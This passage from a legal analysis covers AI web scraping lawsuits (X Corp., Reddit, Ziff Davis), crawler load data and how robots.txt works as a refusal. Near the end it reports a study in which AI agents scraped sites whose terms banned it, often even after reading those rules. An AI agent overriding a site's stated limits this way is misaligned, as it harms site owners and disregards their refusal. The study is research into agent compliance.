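The line between access and copying is less firm than it looks in the table. X Corp. sells access to its data through an application programming interface (API), a channel for automated requests. It argued that customers who used Bright Data's tools would otherwise have paid for the API. Alsup let it seek those lost fees as damage from access, although he warned that the theory might not hold up. Because the fees are largely the price of the data, X Corp. can seek something close to the value of the copying. An injunction against access would also stop the copying. The need to prove harm to the servers keeps a trespass claim from becoming a substitute for copyright, and lost fees do not prove that harm.

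Alsup left room for claims that protect something other than control over copying. A social media company that sued to protect its users' privacy might avoid preemption, because copyright law does not exist to protect privacy. X Corp. cited privacy too, but Alsup did not believe that was the point of its lawsuit, since the company, he wrote, was content to let others copy the posts "so long as it gets paid".

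### Antitrust claims and a settlement

Bright Data answered the new complaint on December 17, 2024 with counterclaims, most of them under federal and state antitrust law. In *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2025) thought the move was bold. He doubted that the two companies competed in the same market but thought one or two of the theories might succeed. He added that scrapers seldom win these disputes outright because they must defeat every valid claim the owner could use to get an injunction.

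On April 18, 2025, Alsup largely refused to dismiss the counterclaims. X's terms banned users from "facilitating" scraping and threatened violators with damages fixed in advance. MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025) reports that he concluded the ban stopped X's data customers from ever buying from a company that scraped X's public pages. He found it plausible that such customers would avoid Bright Data altogether. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reports that Bright Data also alleged X Corp. was trying to help Musk's AI company, xAI, and its chatbot Grok.

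The information monopolies Berzon had warned about could now expose a server's owner to liability. A company that blocks a scraper is controlling its own machines, but owning a server gives it no right to control what happens elsewhere by forbidding its customers to buy from the scraper.

MLex's *X Corp. reply supports quick appeal on US antitrust claims* (2025) reports that X Corp. asked for permission to appeal immediately, complaining that the counterclaims had produced a "sprawling antitrust litigation". In June the companies announced a settlement in principle. *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that the judge paused the case while they worked out the details. The settlement came before any trial on the 99 percent of requests or the $100 million a year, so the November order shows only what an owner can allege to get past a motion to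 dismiss.

### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit, a network of discussion forums, sued Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, on June 4, 2025. It alleged that Anthropic had scraped its users' posts to train Claude. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) lists five claims: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contract and unfair competition. Reddit made no copyright claim. Anthropic said it disagreed with Reddit's claims and would defend itself.

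*Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports Reddit's best-known number, the 100,000 visits that Anthropic's bots allegedly made after Anthropic had said publicly that its crawler no longer visited the site. If true, the allegation is good evidence that Anthropic knew it was unwelcome, but poor evidence of harm. Bidder's Edge sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, and Judge Whyte still found no proof that they had raised eBay's costs. The same number over several months would be hard to detect on a site of Reddit's size. To prove harm, Reddit would need to show that earlier crawling was much heavier, or that the visits were concentrated on a weak point in its system, as X Corp. alleged in its own case.

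Anthropic moved the case to federal court within days, arguing that Reddit was really complaining about copying. Only federal courts can hear copyright claims, so a state-law claim that amounts to a copyright claim belongs there, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes intellectual property attorney Vivek Jayaram as saying that Reddit wanted to avoid copyright claims because they are harder to prove. A simpler explanation is that Reddit, like X Corp., leaves the copyright in posts with its users.

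At a hearing in March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson pressed Anthropic's lawyer on his argument that scraping is equivalent to copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). On March 30 she sent the case back to the state court. She accepted that copyright covered the posts but found an extra element in each of the five claims. Crowell & Moring's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) goes through them:

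- Reddit's user agreement restricts scraping for commercial use, an obligation that copyright law does not impose.
- The claims for unjust enrichment, trespass and unfair competition concerned how Anthropic had allegedly behaved, including getting past technical safeguards and misrepresenting its compliance.
- The claim for interference with contract concerned privacy promises that Reddit had made to its users.

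The extra element in the trespass claim should be harm to the servers, since getting past a safeguard is not enough for the tort in California. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes Thompson's order as referring to "technical trespass and server impairment". But she was describing Reddit's allegations and did not have to decide whether any server had slowed down.

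Judge Alsup, of the same federal court, had reached a different result on X Corp.'s contract claim over copying. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because Thompson was deciding which court should hear the case. The extra-element test could answer that question, but conflict preemption is ordinarily a defence, and a federal defence does not move a case out of state court. Crowell & Moring read Thompson's ruling as a sign that preemption may not shield AI companies from such claims. That may be right for express preemption, but she did not have to reject Alsup's argument that a website's standard terms can obstruct copyright law even if they contain an extra element. Rijo reports that she found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement. But a judge deciding which court should hear a case works mainly from the plaintiff's allegations, so Anthropic can still contest the agreement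 in state court.

Anthropic raised preemption again there in a demurrer, a California filing that argues a complaint fails even if its facts are true. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Anthropic said that every claim rested on the copying of public posts. Reddit answered that Anthropic had also violated Reddit's privacy policies and other limits on the use of its users' data. Miller's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (2026) reported that Kahn seemed receptive to the privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule.

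Judge Alsup had described an exception for privacy but refused to apply it to X Corp. Reddit makes a more direct privacy argument, alleging that Anthropic interfered with promises Reddit had made to its users. Reddit weakens this argument by licensing posts to other AI companies, though a licence can require the buyer to respect users' deletions, which a scraper has not agreed to do. Either way, the argument does little for the trespass claim, because a server handles a request for a deleted post in the same way as any other request.

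Of the claims in Reddit's complaint, trespass is probably the least vulnerable to copyright preemption, since it concerns machines. It is also the claim that requires evidence Reddit has not yet had to produce. If Kahn lets all five claims proceed, Reddit could win its contract claim without proving that Anthropic slowed its site.

### Posts taken from Google's results

Reddit filed its other scraping lawsuit in October 2025, in a federal court in New York. It sued SerpApi, a company that scrapes search engines, along with other scraping firms and Perplexity, an AI search company. Reddit alleges that they took its users' posts from Google's search results, so the suit does not involve Reddit's own servers. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticized the suit.

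If the scrapers took the posts from Google, their requests went to Google's machines. Reddit did not possess those machines, so it could not sue over the load on them, and a scraper that never visited Reddit had no obvious reason to agree to its terms. Without access to Reddit's servers or a contract, a state-law claim comes close to a complaint only about copying.

On July 31, 2026, the judge found some of Reddit's state-law claims preempted. But Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that he largely declined to dismiss the suit, and MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that Reddit can proceed against both companies. Reddit's partial loss is consistent with Alsup's distinction between access and copying, which did not bind the New York judge.

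Reddit's main argument in New York relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a federal statute that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Reddit says the scrapers got past Google's defences against bots. X Corp. added a claim under the same statute in November 2024, and Alsup allowed it because Bright Data did not oppose it at that stage. Such a claim appeals to website owners because it arises under federal copyright law, so copyright preemption can't defeat it, and because they don't have to show that any server slowed down.

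## How much load AI crawlers and agents impose, and whether it meets the harm test

X Corp. got its trespass claim past a motion to dismiss by alleging figures about its own servers, and the case settled before anyone tested them. Public measurements of AI traffic are plentiful, but many come from companies that filter traffic for other people's websites and sell tools to block or charge bots. These companies can count requests, but they rarely know how close a particular server was to its limit, which is usually what the claim depends on under *Hamidi*.

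### What network operators count

Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20 percent of the web. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, based on data to June 2026. The share depends heavily on which requests are counted. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a way for websites to set terms for agents, explains that Cloudflare's figure covers only requests for HTML pages, while the security company Imperva counts every request to its customers. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), compiled from Cloudflare's public data, gives a much lower non-human share for all requests.

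| Operator and period | What it counted | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Imperva, 2025 | All requests to its customers, including calls to APIs | Above 53% |
| Cloudflare, June 2026 | Requests for HTML pages | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, July to September 2026 | All HTTP requests | 35.49% |

Cloudflare's two figures probably differ because a browser loads a page and then requests its images and scripts, which most crawlers skip. These files add many human requests to the total.

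Only part of this automated traffic is AI. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that AI bots made 32.49 percent of requests from bots Cloudflare has verified. Crawlers accounted for 22.12 percent of those verified requests, fetchers for AI search 7.03 percent and assistants 3.35 percent. These figures exclude scrapers that pose as ordinary browsers. For 2025, Cloudflare (2025) attributed 4.5 percent of requests for HTML pages to Google's crawler and 4.2 percent to all other AI bots, although fetches triggered by users grew more than fifteenfold during the year.

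Weiss and her colleagues attribute 52 percent of crawler requests in June 2026 to AI training, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. Over 36 percent came from mixed-use crawlers, such as Google's, which collect pages for both search and AI. Cloudflare had earlier put training at 79 percent for July 2025, but it was then classifying a narrower group of crawlers, so the two series are not directly comparable. TollBit, which sells AI companies licensed access to publishers' sites, found in early 2025 that fetches to answer questions outnumbered training scrapes on its network. Atkinson reports this finding and notes that TollBit seems to have more media companies among its clients. People ask chatbots about the news, so news sites would receive more of those fetches.

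Cloudflare's and Imperva's headline figures do not separately count agents that sign in and act for a customer. If such an agent works through the customer's own browser, a network operator may be unable to distinguish it from the customer. The evidence on load is therefore almost entirely about crawlers and fetchers.

All these companies gain from alarm about bots, which may explain why "more than half" became the headline but is no reason to reject their counts. Averages also don't show the short peaks that overload servers. Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, reports peaks from AI bots of up to 39,000 requests a minute, or 650 a second. A site could receive very little AI traffic over a month and still go down during one such minute.

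### What one question costs a server

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured user-triggered fetches directly. Between September and November 2026 they put test pages on two of their own servers, planted a unique code in each page, and asked AI services questions that could be answered only by reading the page. They then matched the answers to the servers' logs.

Services from OpenAI and Anthropic typically sent one request per question, while xAI's sent a median of six overlapping requests. xAI's requests carried an ordinary browser's label and came from more than a thousand networks. None of the three services ran the page's scripts, so a fetch by OpenAI or Anthropic puts less load on a server than a visit from a person with a browser. OpenAI reused a stored copy of a page for about half an hour, and Anthropic and xAI did so for a day or more, even when a different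 customer was asking. A popular page may therefore be fetched far less often than customers ask about it.

The fetchers behave worse when a server is in trouble, and some send extra requests when it can least handle them. A server can attach a "Retry-After" instruction to an error, specifying how long to wait. When the researchers set this to ten seconds, no service waited and then tried again. Anthropic did not retry, while OpenAI retried too early. After a general server error, OpenAI sent three to eight requests, and xAI sent 57 to 77 when a page redirected endlessly.

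Each test named the page to read, so the counts are requests per page. An assistant may visit a dozen sites to answer an open question. The study also gives no total volume, since only the AI companies know how many questions lead to a fetch.

User-triggered fetches may also reach pages that few people visit. In *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) examined four weeks of logs from their company Glasp, which publishes summaries of YouTube videos. Of the pages that ChatGPT's fetcher visited, 57.8 percent had not been visited by Google's or Bing's crawler in the previous four weeks. Such pages are unlikely to be cached. *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with crawlers, whose varied requests make caches less effective and send more requests to the main servers.

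### Wikimedia's infrastructure

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, has published some of the best figures on load. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, its staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth people and programs used to download images and video had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, and attributed most of the growth to programs copying openly licensed images to train AI models.

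Bots accounted for about 35 percent of page views on Wikimedia sites but at least 65 percent of the most resource-intensive traffic, the requests that nearby caches could not answer and passed to a core data centre. Engineers spotted the bots during a system migration, when they noticed that only a fraction of this traffic ran JavaScript the way browsers do. That method separates programs from people fairly well, but it cannot distinguish an AI company's crawler from a search engine's or a student's script. The Wikimedia Foundation did not report how much the traffic cost.

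When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. A few of its internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users until engineers rerouted the traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation says it could normally have absorbed the surge, but bots had already used up much of the spare capacity.

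An editor of the *Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, answered that the Foundation was partly to blame because it had offered no bulk download of its images for over a decade. Mueller replied that AI companies prefer one tool that works on every site, and that bots also scraped material the Foundation already offered in bulk. Some of the waste seems to come from disorganisation within the companies. Petrillo and Müller write in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* that several teams at one large company may collect the same data without knowing it. The Foundation also has a commercial interest, since it sells high-volume access through Wikimedia Enterprise. In March 2026 the Foundation told developers that it was limiting automated requests to its APIs, with higher limits for logged-in users.

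### Libraries, repositories and open-source projects

Smaller institutions have reported outright failures. In April 2025, Weinberg surveyed 43 libraries, museums, archives and related organisations for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* Traffic had risen at 39 of them, and 27 of those 39 blamed bots at least in part. He concedes that institutions with problems were more likely to answer, and that identifying the source of traffic was "more art than science". Seven respondents were taking no measures against bots, and some had noticed bots that did no harm.

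In an hour of server data provided by one institution, processor use was below 25 percent until shortly before 12:20, when bots pushed it to 100 percent. Staff rebooted the machine, but when it came back at about 12:37, processor use immediately returned to 100 percent because the bots were still there. The server recovered only when they left at around 12:55. Another collection normally received about 500 visits a day, but roughly once a month the number jumped to about 10,000.

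*The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports a survey of members of an international association of repositories, which store research papers and data for free public use. The survey received 66 responses in the same month as Weinberg's. Over 90 percent of respondents reported aggressive bots, usually more than once a week and often with slowdowns or outages. Here too, institutions with complaints had more reason to respond. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory adds that some bots get stuck in loops and request thousands of links that lead nowhere.

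Open-source software projects have similar trouble, and lawsuits are not a practical option for them, according to Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025). A few site owners have measured the traffic from a single crawler, and Atkinson gives two examples. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for software projects, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, including almost 10 in one day. Kyle Wiens of iFixit, a repair-guide site, said that Anthropic's crawler had hit iFixit's servers a million times in 24 hours, an average of about 12 requests a second.

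### Three sites and the harm test

Suppose crawlers push a large platform from 20 to 40 percent of capacity. Weinberg uses these numbers as an example of a change that users would not notice and that would probably cost the site little. The platform has no claim under *Hamidi*, even if the crawlers send billions of requests, because it has lost nothing measurable. It would need evidence of the kind of harm X Corp. alleged, in which requests piled up on particular machines and made them fail.

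The harm test is harder to apply to a non-profit that pays for bandwidth. A larger bill does not make a server work less well, but *Hamidi* may leave room for an owner who can trace the extra cost to one visitor. At an assumed price of five cents a gigabyte, the crawler that took 73 terabytes from Read the Docs would have added $3,650 to the month's bill, and the site could identify the crawler. Wikimedia can show that its pages loaded slowly, which is better evidence of impairment, but it would have to explain why bots were responsible when people watching a video filled its connections for an hour.

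Wikimedia invites reuse of its content, so it would also have to show that the operator lacked consent. The robot policy it announced in April 2025 helps because it allows automated visitors to download media over at most two connections at once, at a combined 25 megabits a second. An operator that opens hundreds of connections therefore lacks permission.

The small site that went offline meets the test most easily, because a server that cannot answer requests is impaired and its owner has lost the use of it. Defendants might argue that half an hour is not a "substantial time", and one of Weinberg's respondents had daily outages of only about three minutes. But the Arizona court that excused a two-minute search of a truck was dealing with a single incident, and an owner whose server fails every day has a stronger argument. That owner can also rely on the separate rule about impaired condition,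 which sets no minimum time.

Small sites have trouble identifying whom to sue. Weinberg's respondents described swarms from hundreds of thousands or even millions of addresses, in which each bot behaved well on its own. One respondent, hit by AI scrapers and search crawlers at the same time, could not tell which had brought the system down. If a site rents its server, the hosting company may be the only one with the right to sue.

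### Why no single operator seems to do harm

A simple queueing model explains why owners struggle to blame one operator. The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from a real site. Suppose requests arrive at random and a server deals with them one at a time, handling μ requests a second on average when busy. If λ requests arrive each second, the average response time, including the wait in the queue, is

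W = 1/(μ − λ).

The server can handle 1,000 requests a second. People send 700, and each AI operator adds 14.

| Who is sending requests | Requests a second | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 700 | 3.3 ms |
| People and 1 operator | 714 | 3.5 ms |
| People and 19 operators | 966 | 29 ms |
| People and 20 operators | 980 | 50 ms |
| People and 21 operators | 994 | 167 ms |
| People and 22 operators | 1,008 | The queue keeps growing |

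Average response time is inversely proportional to spare capacity. The first of the twenty operators reduces spare capacity from 300 requests a second to 286, which hardly affects response time. The twentieth sends the same number of requests but reduces spare capacity from 34 to 20, which adds 21 milliseconds to the average response time.

Each of the twenty operators can argue that its visits alone would have added less than a fifth of a millisecond to the response time. Each can also argue that if it left now, the server would still take 29 milliseconds to respond, almost nine times as long as with human visitors only. The owner can answer that any one operator's departure would cut the response time by about 40 percent. All three claims are true, because an operator's effect depends on whether it is measured with the other nineteen absent or present. Adding up the individual effects doesn't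 give the actual increase of 47 milliseconds. The total is about 3 milliseconds if each operator is measured alone, and about 412 if each is measured by removing it from the full group.

Real sites have caches and many servers, so the curve will differ, but a site's spare capacity shrinks in the same way. Crawlers come in bursts and request pages that take longer to serve, which would make the load worse than the model suggests. An operator who looks only at its own request rate cannot tell how much spare capacity is left.

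### How tort law treats many small contributors

Courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, a test called but-for causation. In the illustration, each of the 22 operators is a but-for cause of the crash, because removing any one of them would leave the server slow but working. With a twenty-third operator, the server would still crash if any one were removed, so none of them is a but-for cause, and that test alone would clear them all.

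American tort law can treat each contributor to a harm as a cause even if the harm would have happened without that contributor. The American Law Institute's third Restatement of Torts, in its 2010 volume on physical harm, gives the example of three people who independently lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain. No one of them could push it over the edge alone, but any two could. When the car goes over, each counts as a cause. The Restatement makes an exception for someone whose contribution was trivial. An operator sending 14 of 1,022 requests a second would argue that its share was trivial, and the server's owner would answer that nearly every share was that small.

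Pollution cases come closer to the crawler problem because they involve many small contributions that add up. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a New York case from the early 1900s, a landowner sued the owners of many mills that discharged waste into a creek. Each mill discharged too little to foul the creek by itself. The court still let the landowner sue them together for an injunction, because the landowner would otherwise have had no remedy for a plain injury.

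This reasoning suits an injunction against crawlers better than it suits damages. Once a lawsuit begins, a crawler's operator knows that others are crawling the site and that the combined traffic is slowing it, so the operator can no longer say the harm was a surprise. The reasoning is also fairer than the argument in *eBay*, where Judge Whyte counted aggregators that might never arrive. For damages, courts usually make each defendant pay only for its own part of the harm if there is a reasonable basis for dividing it. Request counts would provide that basis, and in the illustration each of the twenty operators would owe a twentieth.

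These rules are difficult to carry over to servers. They concern physical damage and pollution, and the owner of a destroyed car can sue without first proving that the car is worth less. For servers, a court would first have to accept that contact which is harmless alone becomes actionable through the harm it helps to cause. The owner must also deal with the crawlers it has invited. If Google's crawler uses more capacity than all twenty AI operators together, they will argue that the owner chose to fill its own server. The better answer is that an owner may reserve its spare capacity for the visitors it wants, as a restaurant may keep tables for regulars, but the owner still has to prove that the unwanted visitors made a difference. Small sites would also have to identify enough operators to make the joint claim worthwhile. Judge Alsup could pass over most of these problems in *X Corp.* because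 of what Bright Data had conceded.

### Lost readers as lost value

Atkinson's theory that AI companies reduce a website's value by answering its readers' questions avoids these difficulties because it does not depend on load. To win, a site would have to put up a real technical barrier and show that the scraper deliberately got past it, but it would not have to show a large loss. An ordinary visitor's reasonable efforts to see the page, such as clearing the browser's cache, would not count as getting past the barrier.

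He supports the theory with figures on how many readers AI companies send back. Cloudflare found that in early August 2025 Anthropic crawled 54,800 pages for every visitor it referred to a website, while OpenAI crawled 895 and Google 4. TollBit's figures for early 2025 were much lower, at 8,692 for Anthropic and 179 for OpenAI, but still far above a traditional search engine's. The Pew Research Center found that people who saw an AI summary in Google's results clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent for people who saw none.

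These figures show a lopsided exchange, but they don't measure how much each site lost because it was crawled. Two studies that Watanabe and Nakayashiki describe come closer to measuring that loss. One estimated that Google's AI summaries reduced search traffic to the English Wikipedia. The other, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), compared publishers' traffic before and after they blocked AI crawlers, and found that those that blocked them ended up with less traffic. Publishers that already expected a decline may have blocked sooner, although the study partly accounts for this by comparing publishers that blocked at different times. If blocking does reduce a site's readership, it is doubtful that readers left because crawlers entered the site.

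The main legal objection comes from *Hamidi*, where the majority refused to count Intel's lost staff time because it was not caused by any effect on the computers. A website suffers a similar loss when readers stop visiting because a chatbot has told them what it contains. Atkinson answers that the justices considered only Intel's computers because nobody had argued about a website's value, so they did not reject that argument. He is right that *Hamidi* involved no website. But Judge Hamilton later rejected a version of his argument in WhatsApp's case against NSO, because WhatsApp had confused its servers with its service.

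Atkinson could reply that she proved his point, since he treats the website and the server as separate property. But a crawler's request reaches the server, whose value as a machine does not change when readers leave. The website loses value as a business, but his theory represents that business by its domain name, and a request for a page does nothing to the name. He needs one piece of property that the crawler both touches and makes less valuable, and courts have so far treated the server and the website as separate.

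His theory would also make trespass claims more vulnerable to a copyright preemption defence. Judge Thompson sent Reddit's suit against Anthropic back to state court partly because she thought the trespass claim involved more than copying. If the harm is that readers prefer a chatbot's version of an article, the claim looks much more like a complaint about copying, and a publisher that owns its articles can already raise that harm in a copyright suit. A slow or crashed server does not overlap with copyright in this way, so an owner with evidence of both kinds of harm has good reason to lead with the server evidence.

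## Ziff Davis v. OpenAI: robots.txt, signed agents and what counts as a refusal

A trespass claim against a crawler requires a refusal as well as harm. Anyone who puts a site on the public internet invites strangers to send it requests, and Judge Graham held in *CompuServe* that the owner can withdraw the invitation. The owner has to make the withdrawal visible, because under the second Restatement of Torts, words or conduct that a visitor reasonably takes as consent count as consent, whatever the owner privately wanted. An owner who dislikes AI crawlers but does nothing to show it will therefore struggle to argue that they lacked consent. The easiest way to object is to publish a robots.txt file.

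### What a robots.txt file can do

Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994 because a growing number of web robots were visiting sites without any rules, according to Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as a proposed standard in 2022. The owner puts a plain text file at a fixed address on the site, such as example.com/robots.txt. A short one might read:

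```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
Crawl-delay: 30
```

In this file, the owner asks GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI, to fetch nothing. The asterisk covers every other bot. The owner asks those bots to skip the search pages, which take a lot of work to serve, and to wait 30 seconds between requests. ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI uses to fetch a page when a customer asks about it, falls under the asterisk, so it may read every article on the site.

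The server does not enforce robots.txt rules, and under the standard they "are not a form of access authorization". *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) adds that owners can't name a bot they haven't heard of, so the only way to exclude unknown bots is to exclude all of them. The file also covers only direct visits, so a company can still get the same pages from someone who has already copied them.

Many website owners ban scraping in their terms of service but not in robots.txt. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) examined 1,895 of the most visited English-language websites and found that 1,525 banned scraping in their terms, but 1,024 of those had no matching ban in robots.txt. A company whose crawler obeys robots.txt could plausibly argue in court that such a site appeared to let it in.

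### The ruling on section 1201

Ziff Davis owns more than 45 publications and brands, including CNET, Mashable and PCMag, and puts few of them behind paywalls. Its lawsuit against OpenAI alleged that GPTBot had copied its articles despite robots.txt instructions not to. None of the nine claims was for trespass. One relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Reddit also used in its suit over posts taken from Google's results.

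Ziff Davis had to show that robots.txt "effectively controls access" to its articles and that OpenAI had circumvented it. Under the statute, a measure controls access if it ordinarily requires a visitor to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get in, as a password does. Circumventing a measure means descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without that authority.

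On December 15, 2025, Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's circumvention claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Ziff Davis had not shown that robots.txt controls access to its pages, or that ignoring the file is circumvention. He wrote that robots.txt controls access to a page no more than a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" controls access to a lawn. A crawler can load the page without a key. He compared circumvention to decrypting a file or breaking into a computer system, whereas a crawler's operator only has to disregard a request.

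Ziff Davis had relied on *Healthcare Advocates* (2007), in which a federal court in Pennsylvania treated robots.txt as an access control. In that case, the file actually prevented users of the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, from viewing the archived pages. The judge also warned against applying the finding to robots.txt files in general.

Ziff Davis then sought to amend its complaint, alleging that reputable operators build their bots to obey robots.txt by default. It also alleged that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use the file, found that obeying it hindered its own work, and reconfigured GPTBot to ignore it. On December 18, Stein refused the amendment as futile because, even on those facts, the file had no effect on a bot unless the bot's maker chose to heed it. The file was therefore still "precatory", meaning that it only expressed a wish.

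Ziff Davis had a fair point that the words "avoid" and "bypass" are broad enough to cover reprogramming a bot to skip a check. Its main difficulty was showing that robots.txt controls access. If a request counted as an access control because most people honoured it, a line reading "please do not copy" would have the same legal protection as encryption. The question may come up in Canada, where publishers have made similar claims against OpenAI in Ontario. According to Barry Sookman's blog, a court there might refer to the American cases because the two countries' statutes are similar.

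### Whether a sign is enough for trespass

The lawn comparison may help owners in a trespass case. Someone who walks past a "keep off the grass" sign is trespassing even without breaking through anything, because the sign ended any permission the public had. Stein had to decide only whether robots.txt controlled access. Chang and He compare a file that excludes all bots to a "no trespassing" sign and treat it as clear evidence that the owner did not consent. The owner would still have to prove harm.

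*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, also reads the ruling as limited to section 1201, but predicts that scrapers could cite it as a reason to ignore robots.txt. The post links the ruling to *Van Buren*'s gates-up-or-down inquiry, and a mere request is hard to describe as a closed gate. But that inquiry concerns the CFAA, whereas trespass to chattels depends on consent, which an owner can refuse without building a barrier. Few judges have considered the legal effect of robots.txt. A search of a large case database for the post found only 17 results that mentioned "robots.txt" or "robot exclusion".

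The owner also has to show that the operator had notice. In *CompuServe*, Graham doubted that a policy posted somewhere on the network was enough. Robots.txt largely meets that objection because the file is always at the same address, where operators know to look. A server log showing that a bot fetched the file and then a forbidden page would be excellent evidence. Unfortunately, relying on such logs rewards operators whose bots never request the file. Judges could avoid that result by asking what the operator must have known, since a company that publishes its bot's name so that owners can exclude it can hardly claim ignorance.

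Chang and He also argue that fetching a site's robots.txt file and then its pages can create a contract. They rely on *Register.com*, in which the appeals court held that people who take a benefit knowing its conditions accept those conditions. But an owner who excludes a bot entirely, which is the case owners care about most, has offered it nothing, so no contract exists, as Chang and He concede. A Beijing court held that the search company Baidu's robots.txt file was not a contract with its rival Qihoo 360, but that ignoring it violated the industry's commercial ethics. In the European Union, copyright owners can forbid commercial text and data mining by machine-readable means, which gives the file more force there.

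### How well bots obey

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that most of the big companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt in 2024. Seven did, including GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, but ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the file and ignored it. Of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never requested the file.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 bots that identified themselves by name while visiting 36 of their university's websites over 40 days. On one busy site they used three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each, and the bots complied less with each version. Part of this decline may not be real, since a bot that rarely visits will satisfy a request to wait between pages even if it never read the file. Some of the violations also came from impostors using the names of more compliant bots.

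User-triggered fetchers are a harder case. In tests in autumn 2026, Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 percent of its page requests. They saw no such request from OpenAI's fetcher and none they could trace to xAI's. Their file allowed every bot, so the tests don't show whether a fetcher that reads robots.txt would obey a ban. OpenAI says the rules "may not apply" because a person starts these fetches. That is reasonable up to a point, since nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt. But a browser shows the page to a person, while the fetcher passes it to a program, and many owners object to that.

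Imperial and colleagues asked six AI models, acting as agents, to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 sites that banned scraping in their terms, robots.txt or both. Given a plain instruction, five of the models almost never refrained, and xAI's Grok refrained 11 percent of the time. When the researchers pasted each site's rules into the prompt, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with them more than 70 percent of the time. When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused 99.7 percent of the time, but it also refused on 98.5 percent of the sites without a ban, so it was probably reacting to the instruction. In a separate test, 180 people complied about as often as the agents.

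This test is harsh because it counts loading one public page as a violation, and a court might not hold visitors to terms they had never seen. Agents often scraped even after looking up the rules, which is more worrying. A company whose agent has fetched a refusal will struggle to claim it had no notice. The Canadian judge in *Century 21* has already held that automating a visit does not let the person behind it avoid a site's terms.

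### Stronger ways to refuse

The table lists an owner's options roughly from the least legal force to the most, as they would probably work in California.

| Way of refusing | Legal force | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Evidence of refusal | Keeps out bots whose operators choose to obey |
| Terms of service | Contract claim against a visitor who knew of them | Stops no one by itself |
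| Cease-and-desist letter | Clear notice to the recipient, and an end to permission under the CFAA on password-protected pages | Works if the recipient fears a lawsuit |
| Rate limits and challenges | Evidence of refusal, and perhaps a section 1201 claim against anyone who evades them | Slow down ordinary scrapers, but determined ones get through |
| Login wall | CFAA claim against anyone who enters without permission | Keeps out everyone without an account, including readers |

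A letter proves notice better than a rate limit does, but the owner needs to know whom to write to. Under *hiQ*, a letter probably does not make reading a public page a CFAA violation. Rate limits work against visitors the owner cannot identify, but a visitor may run into one without realising that the owner objects.

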